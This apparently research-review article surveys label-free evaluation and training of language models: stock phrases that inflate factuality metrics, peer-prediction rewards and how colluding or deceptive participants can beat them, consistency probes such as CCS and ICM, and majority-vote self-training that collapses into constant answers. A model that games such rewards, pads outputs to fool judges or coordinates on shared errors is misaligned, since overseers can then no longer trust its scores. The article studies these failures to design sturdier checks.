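In one example, a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date in Britain scored 0.33 on AlignScore. Adding a sentence stating that the summary was consistent with the document raised the score to 0.76. Ramprasad and Wallace chose this example for its large effect, but the average gains were also often larger than the score gap between strong models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and much smaller ones. Adding a stock phrase could therefore move a weaker summariser above a stronger one on a leaderboard.

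These experiments changed finished summaries and did not train a summariser on the scores. In earlier work, published in 2022, Faisal Ladhak, Esin Durmus and colleagues tested whether systems designed to be more faithful had simply learned to copy. They compared these systems with control models that copied to a similar degree. The systems did not consistently do better than the controls, so some of their apparent progress could have come from copying more. The researchers then trained a selector to choose summaries that were both faithful and less dependent on the source's wording. People judged its choices more faithful than a baseline system's summaries, even though they copied less. Comparing systems at the same level of copying is useful because it separates the effect of copying from other gains in faithfulness, but it does not check whether a summary includes the important points.

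Copied sentences can also mislead. Suppose an article reads: "Smith said the drug was safe. Jones disagreed. He resigned on Monday." A summary that keeps only the first and last sentences implies that Smith resigned. Because both sentences appear in the article, a score that checks them one at a time could miss the error. Shiyue Zhang, David Wan and Mohit Bansal reported in 2023 that people found at least one problem of this broad kind in 30% of 1,600 summaries made by copying from the source.

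Direct rating by GPT-4o-mini was the most promising repair in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and the stock phrases hardly affected its ratings. QuestEval's scores were also unaffected by the added source sentences, but they barely changed when summaries were corrected, so their stability was not much use.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a different weakness, because they depended partly on what the model had learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contain false claims, then had it rate one summary that matched the document and another that was true in the real world but contradicted the document. It rated the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate. The altered documents also narrowed the gap between its ratings of supported and unsupported summaries. Newer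 models may do better, but a judge with this weakness is least reliable when the source is fiction, contains misinformation or reports something that has changed since the judge's training.

Combining several scores helps only if the same trick does not raise most of them. If a stock phrase raised four scores by 0.12 each and left the other two unchanged, the average of the six would still rise by 0.08. Using the lowest score would prevent this gain as long as one method ignored the phrase and all the scores were on comparable scales. But one method's mistake could then give a good summary a low score, as when UniEval or MiniCheck marks down an accurate sentence because it contains a negative. Choosing which scores to combine therefore requires testing them on the same edits, including corrections that should raise the result and padding that should not.

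## What agreement can reveal when nobody knows the right answer

Testing a score on corrections and padding requires someone who knows which version is better. Often nobody does, or finding out takes too much time or money. Researchers in mechanism design, which studies how rules and payments shape behaviour, have long asked how to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. Their results are relevant to models because paying two people for matching answers creates the same incentive as an agreement reward. A model can respond to that incentive without thinking strategically, since training moves it towards whatever earns the reward.

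### Why "bird" beats "woodcock"

The best-known example is the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004 to label images. The game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. Each player types words without seeing the other's, and the first word that both have typed becomes the label. Every match earns the same number of points, and a pair has two and a half minutes to label up to 15 pictures. By July 2008, at least 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million labels.

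Suppose a player recognises the bird in a picture as a woodcock. If 90% of possible partners would type "bird" and only 10% "woodcock", the player should type "bird". The more precise label is correct, but it earns points only if the partner knows it too.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) models this choice. Each picture has a list of suitable words, ranked by how common they are. A low-effort player thinks only of the most common ones, while a high-effort player draws from the whole list. Each player then decides what order to type their words in. If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make a low effort and type common words first, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds unless all the words are equally common.

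Low effort scores better in this model even though high effort carries no penalty. A simplified version with one word per player shows why. Suppose four words have frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A low-effort player draws only from the top two, while a high-effort player draws from all four. With a low-effort partner, low effort produces a match 51% of the time and high effort 36%. With a high-effort partner, low effort produces a match 36% of the time and high effort 30%.

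The game's designers tried to get more varied labels by using taboo words. Once enough players have entered a word for a picture, the game displays it beside the picture and no longer accepts it, so later players who see "bird" on the list have to think of another word. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (Jain and Parkes, 2008) describes taboo words but does not model them.

Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that the new labels were often easy to guess. Their program played without seeing the pictures, using only a language model trained on earlier labels. It matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Jain and Parkes cite the same work as finding that 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man", and that colours made up more than 10% of the taboo words in a sample of about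 14,500 images. The agreed labels could still be accurate, since a person who saw the picture had also typed them. But a label that a program can guess without seeing the picture adds little to the labels the image already has.

One remedy is to give more points for rare words. In a second model, Jain and Parkes assume that players would rather match on a rare word than match quickly. Typing the rarest words first is then an equilibrium for two players who make the same effort. High effort is also an equilibrium if word frequencies follow the typical pattern of English and each step to a rarer word adds the same number of points. Like the rarity bonuses for language models described earlier, this scheme needs a separate check on correctness, which here is that the partner must type the same word.

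### What paying for agreement can obtain

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses every two-player game in which both players receive the same question and their reward falls as the distance between their answers grows. For a transcription task, the distance could be the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other.

They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer based on their common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If everyone can recognise a bird but only some people can recognise a woodcock, "bird" is common knowledge but "woodcock" is not, even if both players are birdwatchers, as long as neither can be sure that the other is. The proof is that both players can work out the common-knowledge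 answer, so if one gives it, the other earns the full reward by giving it too and less by giving anything else.

The person paying doesn't need to know what the players can observe, but each player must know what the other can observe. Neither knows what the other has actually seen. They start with the same beliefs about how likely each situation is, answer without communicating, and care only about the reward.

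Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can guarantee more specific answers without some assumption about the players' information. Suppose Amanda can tell a woodcock from a snipe but Ben can't. Ben answers the same way for both birds, so a rule that compares her answers with his can't pay more for "woodcock" when the bird is a woodcock and more for "snipe" when it's a snipe.

Players may not even reach the common-knowledge answer. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, Amanda and Ben earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and must say whether the right answer is a star or a triangle. There are three possible situations:

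| Situation | Probability | Right answer | What Amanda learns | What Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Star | It is 1 | It is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | Triangle | It is 2 or 3 | It is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | Triangle | It is 2 or 3 | It is 3 |

Suppose Amanda expects Ben to be honest. When he learns that the situation is 1 or 2, he will say "star", which is right 53% of the time. When Amanda learns that the situation is 2 or 3, she is certain that the answer is a triangle. But situation 2 is the more likely, and Ben would say "star" there, so she does better by saying "star" too. She then says "star" in every situation, so Ben should do the same. Both players therefore say "star" even in situation 3, where they both know that the answer is a triangle.

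In this example, a triangle is the right answer 60% of the time. Waggoner and Chen show that the same reasoning can lead players to always give an answer that is almost never right. Questions about an average are safer, because this reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer if the reward falls with the squared distance between the two answers.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler condition. Simple matching makes honesty an equilibrium if, whatever a player observes, the other player is most likely to have observed the same thing. Suppose a moderator finds a post offensive but expects 60% of colleagues to find it acceptable. Marking it acceptable is more likely to produce a match, so moderators in this position will report the majority view too often.

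Players can also ignore the question. If both always type "a", they match every time, and neither gains by changing alone. The ESP game's designers had to guard against this kind of cheating, which is the human counterpart of constant-answer collapse. Waggoner and Chen prove that almost every payment rule for unverifiable answers has an equilibrium in which the answers carry no information. A designer can't remove these equilibria, but can set payments so that honest answers earn more.

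### Subtracting matches on different questions

If Amanda and Ben both give the same answer to every question, they always match, even when Amanda's answer to one question is compared with Ben's answer to another. Honest answers match more often on the same question than on different ones. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this difference to design a payment rule for questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) simplified the proof and extended the rule to questions with more than two possible answers.

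Amanda and Ben each answer several similar questions. A program picks one question that both have answered and pays 1 if their answers match. It then compares Amanda's answer to a second question with Ben's answer to a third, and subtracts 1 if those match.

Let P(i, j) be the probability that Amanda observes i and Ben observes j on the same question, and let P(i) be the probability that either of them observes i. If the questions are independent, honest players earn an average of

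Σ P(i, i) − Σ P(i)².

In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, both players observe "yes" on 40% of questions and both observe "no" on 30%. They differ on the remaining 30%, equally often in each direction, so each observes "yes" 55% of the time.

| What both players do | Matches on the same question | Matches on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
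| Always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say "yes" at random, 55% of the time | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0 |

Simple matching would give a score of 1 for always saying "yes" and only 0.70 for honesty. With the subtraction, a player who ignores the questions scores zero on average, whatever the other player does, because answers that don't depend on the question match equally often in both comparisons.

The rule assumes that the questions are similar and independent, that players can't tell which ones the program will use for the subtraction, and that players care about their average payment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student grading classmates' work may care only about reaching a certain letter grade, and could then gain from a dishonest strategy with a lower average score.

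Questions with more than two possible answers must meet a further condition. Observing one answer must make it less likely that the other player observed any different answer. Essay grades often break this condition, because a grader who would give an essay 1 out of 5 has reason to expect a 2 from someone else. Both graders can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 peer-graded questions from online courses, with 325,523 assessments. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

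Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two different answers as a match if they occur on the same question more often than chance would predict, that is, if P(i, j) > P(i)P(j). Grades of 1 and 2 then count as matching, so graders gain nothing by merging them. No strategy earns more than honesty, and ignoring the question still earns zero.

However, the mechanism does not always reward fine distinctions. Suppose people label pictures of monkeys, apes, leopards and cheetahs. They often disagree about whether a picture shows a monkey or an ape, so the mechanism counts those two labels as a match. A player who says "monkey" for both earns as much as one who tells them apart. Only about half of the 104 grading questions had no such interchangeable answers.

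Collusion is a more serious problem. The guarantees assume that players' answers depend only on what they were supposed to observe, but Alice Gao and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that players can coordinate on something else. Suppose half of the pictures are mostly blue, and both players say "yes" to those and "no" to the rest. They match on every shared question and half the time on different questions, so they earn 0.5, compared with 0.195 for honesty. The subtraction doesn't prevent this because their answers vary with the picture.

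Coordination need not be deliberate. Two models with the correlated errors described earlier can score highly by sharing a misconception, because the rule measures whether answers are correlated, not whether they are true. Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against known answers, which works only if someone can find the right answer to at least some questions.

### Peer prediction for language models

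The payment rules above are examples of peer prediction, which rewards a report according to how it relates to other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to evaluate and train language models. Several participant models answer a question in their own words. An expert model, often much smaller, estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target) before and after reading another's (the source). The source earns

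log P(target | source) − log P(target).

If reading the source raises the target's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, the source's score is log 3, or about 1.10. The score is zero if the probability stays the same and negative if it falls. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps to predict even other models' mistakes, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

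Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when both groups are large and come from the same population. The theorems cover one participant deceiving alone, not several colluding.

A small expert model may also help colluders by falling short of the ideal expert assumed in the theory. If every participant always gave the same stock answer, an ideal expert would learn to predict it, so reading one copy would not make another more probable. An expert that had not learned this might assign the answer a much higher probability after reading a copy, and so reward it.

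To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. Four copies of the original model wrote these answers, one of them under instructions to deceive. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

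This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on direct ratings of the answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four participants were honest, so the answers that best predicted the others were likely to be honest too. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if most participants gave the same false answer.

A separate test of scoring, without training, suggests that the balance of honest and deceptive participants matters. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, and were mixed only when three of the four were deceptive.

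Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict many answers by itself, while a weak one depends more on what it reads, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. They also measured how strongly the scores correlated with whether answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
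|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, so the sign of these correlations matters more than their size. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A smaller expert is not always better, but when an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time, compared with only 44% for a 3-billion-parameter expert.

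Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. Peer prediction may therefore greatly reduce the need for gold labels, but using it safely still requires some.

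### Logical consistency as a sign of truth

Agreement within a single model can also carry information. If a model internally represents what is true, it should represent a statement and its negation as having opposite truth values. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to search a model's internal activations for knowledge that might be more accurate than its written answers.

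Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both and trains a probe, without any labels, to convert them into a probability of being true. Let p⁺ be this probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "no" statement. Training minimises the average of

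[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. Alone, it would allow the probe to give every statement a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. That term alone isn't enough either, because the probe could give both statements a probability of zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
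|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering "yes" to every question would also bring the loss to zero. CCS prevents this by subtracting the average activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activation, and doing the same for the "no" statements with their own average. The probe's score, before it is converted to a probability, is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant b. After the subtraction, the average score is b for both groups, so the probe can't rate every "yes" statement as true and every "no" statement as false.

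The last two rows of the table show that the loss can't identify which of two opposite sets of answers is true. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of both and reported the higher figure. Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. In a further test, prompts full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model was still 83.8% accurate. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this is promising but limited evidence that a probe can find knowledge that a model's answers don't show.

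Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy these conditions, whereas Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, suppose p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both losses are then zero for every question, although the answers have nothing to do with truth.

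The proof shows only that such a probe is possible. Training might not find it, and a simple probe might not be able to represent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. CCS learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

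In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert. CCS learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In models trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt stated the opinion more forcefully. In a different task, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

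Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Standard methods that look for the main pattern of variation gave similar results without a consistency loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. A consistent record of truth must meet the logical conditions, but they are far from sufficient to identify it.

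### Making labels predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false so that a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. Developers can then train the model on these labels. For a set of labelled claims D, the score is

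U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D),

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, I(D) counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum measures mutual predictability.

Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" and the reverse of each. If the claim favouring honesty is labelled true, the model can predict that the claim favouring correct code is also true, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. Swapping all the labels would be just as logically consistent, but the model assigns that a lower probability. ICM can therefore choose between opposite sets of answers, which CCS can't do.

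Mutual predictability alone has a degenerate solution, which is to give every claim the same label. Suppose there are 100 claims in 50 mirrored pairs, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". If all the other labels are "true", the model might give "true" a probability of 0.99 for the remaining one. With correct labels, the average probability might be about 0.90. The sums of log-probabilities would then be about −1 for identical labels and −10.5 for correct ones, so identical labels would score much higher.

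Logical constraints are meant to rule this out, since the two claims in a mirrored pair can't both be true, but the penalty for contradictions may be too small to do this by itself. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the predictability term in the example is −50 for identical labels and −527 for the alternative. Identical labels contain 50 contradictions, but even if the formula counts each one twice, their total is −150, still much better than −527.

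Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. It starts with a few randomly labelled claims, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. When two labels conflict, it chooses the consistent combination with the highest score. It keeps the new label if the overall score has risen. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start.

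Without the constraints, the labels almost always became identical on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and removing the constraints there did only moderate harm. The TruthfulQA constraint was that two different answers can't both be true, which still allows every answer to be labelled false. The model's own ability to distinguish true claims from false ones must therefore account for much of the result on TruthfulQA.

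The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels, and of CCS. The GSM8K task was to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and the last task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | ICM | Gold or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
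| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | Not reported |

ICM almost matched gold labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it beat training labels from individual people, although the answer key there was a majority vote among four people. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability that the model would not have learned well from human labels. Wen and colleagues at first suspected that the real labels had leaked into training, so they repeated the experiments with a file that contained no labels. One of them also independently reproduced the findings with another model.

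ICM's labels also worked better than gold labels with enough random errors added to make them equally accurate. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes may fit that understanding too, which would make them harder to find by checking the labels for consistency.

ICM can only find concepts that the model already associates with the question, and these may not include the one the developer had in mind. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task designed to be impossible. They created pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

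Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a stronger reward model, so they also depend on that model's accuracy.

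### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, 2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the log of the joint probability of all of a model's answers, calculated by predicting the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. Maximising it favours answers that are easy to describe together, given what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining supplies the missing supervision, so the method should succeed when the pretrained model is a good guide to the right answers. They prove that using the best available guide maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but they did not test it against other kinds of regularisation.

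ICM differs from this definition because it predicts every label from all the others, so labels can support each other in a circle. Suppose the model gives a set of labels a joint probability of 1 in 1,000 but can predict any one label with certainty from the rest. The log of the joint probability is −6.9, while the mutual-predictability score is zero, the highest possible. ICM can therefore give a perfect score to a set of labels that is unlikely as a whole. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about beliefs that justify each other.

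*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods that train models without labels, or with labels only for easier tasks. Its datasets contain prominent features unrelated to truth, unequal numbers of true and false examples, or questions that the model can't answer. All the prompting and probing methods it tested did worse when a prominent feature competed with truth, and unequal numbers sometimes harmed them too. The methods were also often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some distracting features but did not solve the problem. Earlier results came from idealised datasets, so they may have been too optimistic. In real use, such failures could go unnoticed because there would be no gold labels.

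## Design choices that keep agreement from becoming the goal

Developers who train on agreement can try to prevent these failures by changing the source of the votes, the reward criteria or the length of training, or by adding evidence from outside the model. Researchers have compared several of these designs with plain majority voting, mostly using small open models and mathematics problems. Some clearly delay collapse or preserve variety, but none makes a model's votes a reliable sign of correctness on questions it consistently gets wrong.

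### Swapping votes between two wordings

*Co-rewarding* trains a model on two versions of each question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the question in a new setting, which is meant to keep the mathematics and the answer the same. The main model then answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the original sets the rewards for the paraphrase, and the majority answer to the paraphrase sets the rewards for the original. If the majority answer is 12 for the original and 15 for the paraphrase, an answer to the original is rewarded only if it is 15. A mistake caused by the wording of one version therefore earns no reward unless it is also the majority answer to the other.

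Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH-500 and 93.7% on GSM8K after training on 7,500 MATH problems and their paraphrases, with the majority answer to each version used as the label for the other. Training with plain majority voting gave 79.8% and 89.8%, but used half as many questions. Training on both versions without swapping the answers gave 80.2% and 93.5%, so almost all the gain on GSM8K came from adding the paraphrases. Swapping mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.2%.

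The method still collapsed on the DAPO problems. *Co-rewarding* suggests that the MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. Even with varied rephrasing, a model that answers 0 to both versions of every question earns the full reward.

Swapped votes can also reduce variety. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same 83 AMC questions it was tested on. Its average accuracy over 64 samples was 45.8% with swapped votes and 44.4% with plain voting. But swapped votes lowered its pass@64 from 75.9% before training to 73.5%, while plain voting raised it to 85.5%.

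### Taking votes from a slower copy

Another version of the method takes its labels from a teacher, which starts as a copy of the model. At each step, the program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards those of the model in training, the student:

teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student.

The student earns a reward for matching the majority answer among eight of the teacher's rollouts. Because α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, the teacher changes fairly quickly at first and then hardly at all. After 300 steps of this schedule, the original parameters would still make up a little over 20% of the teacher's average. A sudden change in the student's answers therefore has little immediate effect on the labels it is trained on.

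A third version combines the two ideas by having the teacher vote on the paraphrase. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Vote on the other wording | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slower teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Slower teacher, other wording | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
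| Gold labels | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Plain voting improved quickly in these experiments and then collapsed, which means much of the teacher's advantage comes from stability. The teacher also has to keep learning. When *Co-rewarding* froze the teacher, the accuracy of its labels hardly changed during training, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.0% on MATH-500 instead of 80.6%.

However, a teacher that learns from the student can also learn its mistakes. If the student keeps giving a wrong answer for long enough, the teacher will begin to give it too, and then reward it. The runs on DAPO lasted 300 to 330 steps, or about three passes through the problems. They are good evidence that a slow teacher delays collapse, but the teacher still learns from the student, which could cause problems in a longer run.

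### Favouring answers that survive a paraphrase

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, use paraphrases to choose a single label for both versions. The model writes the paraphrase itself and answers both wordings. Let p₀ be an answer's share of the rollouts for the original question and p₁ its share for the paraphrase. The program chooses the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

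2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

which is low whenever either share is low.

| Answer | Share, original | Share, paraphrase | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 10% | 35% | 17% |
| Correct | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Pooling all the votes would select the wrong answer here, while the harmonic mean selects the correct one. But if the wrong answer got 50% of the votes for each wording, its harmonic mean would also be 50%, and it would win.

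The theory behind the rule assumes that the correct answer is about equally likely for any two equivalent questions, while the probability of a wrong answer depends on the wording. Wang and colleagues score each candidate by I(Z; A) − 2I(Z; X), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Z records whether a rollout gave the candidate answer, A is the rollout's answer and X is the wording. The second term penalises answers whose frequency depends on the wording. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the harmonic mean picks the answer that maximises an approximation of this score.

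With the same total number of rollouts, Self-Harmony achieved higher accuracy than plain voting on MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 69.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from 79.0% to 80.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 46.4% to 55.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Self-Harmony ranked first or tied for first in 28 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. For rival methods whose accuracy fell sharply during training, the comparison used their highest score, so Self-Harmony did not rank higher simply because they collapsed.

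The harmonic mean accounts for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with majority voting and kept the rest of the method, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.5% to 77.3% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 79.8% to 79.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. They also applied the harmonic mean and a pooled vote to the same rollouts throughout training. The harmonic mean produced better labels at first, but its advantage shrank to zero as the model's answers became more alike.

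The method also depends on the model's ability to rephrase a question without changing its meaning. In a sample of rewritten GSM8K problems, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both versions only 88.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 98.4% on the originals to 87.3% on the rewrites. One faulty rewrite changed ten packs of fries to a hundred. Another, which the paper lists among its successful examples, described the expenses of owning a kitten but left out all the prices.

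Even a perfect paraphrase helps only with mistakes that depend on wording. If a model adds two successive 10% discounts to get 20%, it will probably make the same mistake whether the question is about shoes, train tickets or hotel rooms.

### Weighing reasoning and confidence

A correct minority might also stand out because its rollouts reason in similar ways and are more confident. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, connect rollouts that give the same answer and calculate the strength of each connection as

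(0.1 + 0.9s) × √(w₁w₂),

where s is the similarity of the two rollouts' reasoning, and w₁ and w₂ are weights based on their confidence. Rollouts with different answers have no connection. The program compares the reasoning by looking for shared four-character sequences, and measures confidence by the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens.

Every rollout starts with equal influence. The method then repeatedly increases the influence of rollouts with above-average support from the others and reduces the influence of the rest, until the values settle. The answer with the most influence becomes the label. The method also gives larger rewards to rollouts that fit the winning group well, and makes smaller updates on questions where that group is only loosely connected. If the method doesn't use reasoning and confidence, it chooses the same label as ordinary majority voting.

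Mehrish and Vascon calculate when a minority can win. If n rollouts give the correct answer and a larger number, m, give the same wrong answer, the connections in the correct group must be stronger by a factor of more than

(m − 1)/(n − 1).

With 8 correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the required factor is 3.3. Similarity in reasoning can't provide that much by itself. The program's similarity measure keeps s between 0.5 and 1, so the first part of the formula lies between 0.55 and 1, and one group can have an advantage of at most 1.8. The rest has to come from confidence. Mehrish and Vascon found a confidence gap large enough to multiply the required factor by about 0.29, which would bring it just below 1 in this example.

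Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Using confidence without the connections gave 20.5 points, and using the connections without confidence gave 19.5, less than voting. Combining the two therefore helps, but the average advantage over voting is only 1.3 points. The largest gains came where the vote was uncertain. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 77.0% on MATH-500 with CoRE and 71.7% with voting.

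With Qwen3-8B, CoRE did worse than voting, scoring 42.8% against 46.7% on AIME and 37.4% against 42.0% on GPQA, although the voting results on GPQA varied by almost five points between runs. Mehrish and Vascon attribute the GPQA result to nearly unanimous votes, but unanimity should produce a tie, not a loss. Another possible explanation is that the wrong rollouts are the more confident ones, in which case the same formula makes it harder for the correct answer to win. Training on agreement could make confident mistakes more common, since it increases confidence in whichever answer wins.

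### Rewarding unusual reasoning

A developer can leave the vote unchanged and make the reward depend on more than agreement. Motion-weighted video scores and combinations of factuality metrics do this for other tasks. For reasoning problems, *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called EVOL-RL that adds a reward for novelty.

The program converts the reasoning in each rollout into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates a novelty score,

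u = 1 − (average similarity + highest similarity)/2.

The average covers rollouts on the same side of the vote, meaning those that match the majority answer or those that don't. The highest similarity is with any other rollout. On each side, the program rescales u so that the least novel rollout gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. The reward is then

- 0.5 + 0.5u for a rollout that matches the majority answer;
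- −1 + 0.5u for one with another answer;
- −1 for one without a readable numerical answer.

Three rollouts that match the majority and have rescaled novelty scores of 0, 0.4 and 1 would receive rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Plain voting would give each of them a reward of 1, so the most novel solution would have no advantage.

Zhou and colleagues make two further changes. They give a bonus for high entropy in the model's choice of the next token, and they let a single update raise the probability of a promising response further than usual. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base:

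| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | Majority voting | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | MATH-500 | 67.4%, 89.6% | 75.4%, 86.9% | 80.0%, 93.3% |
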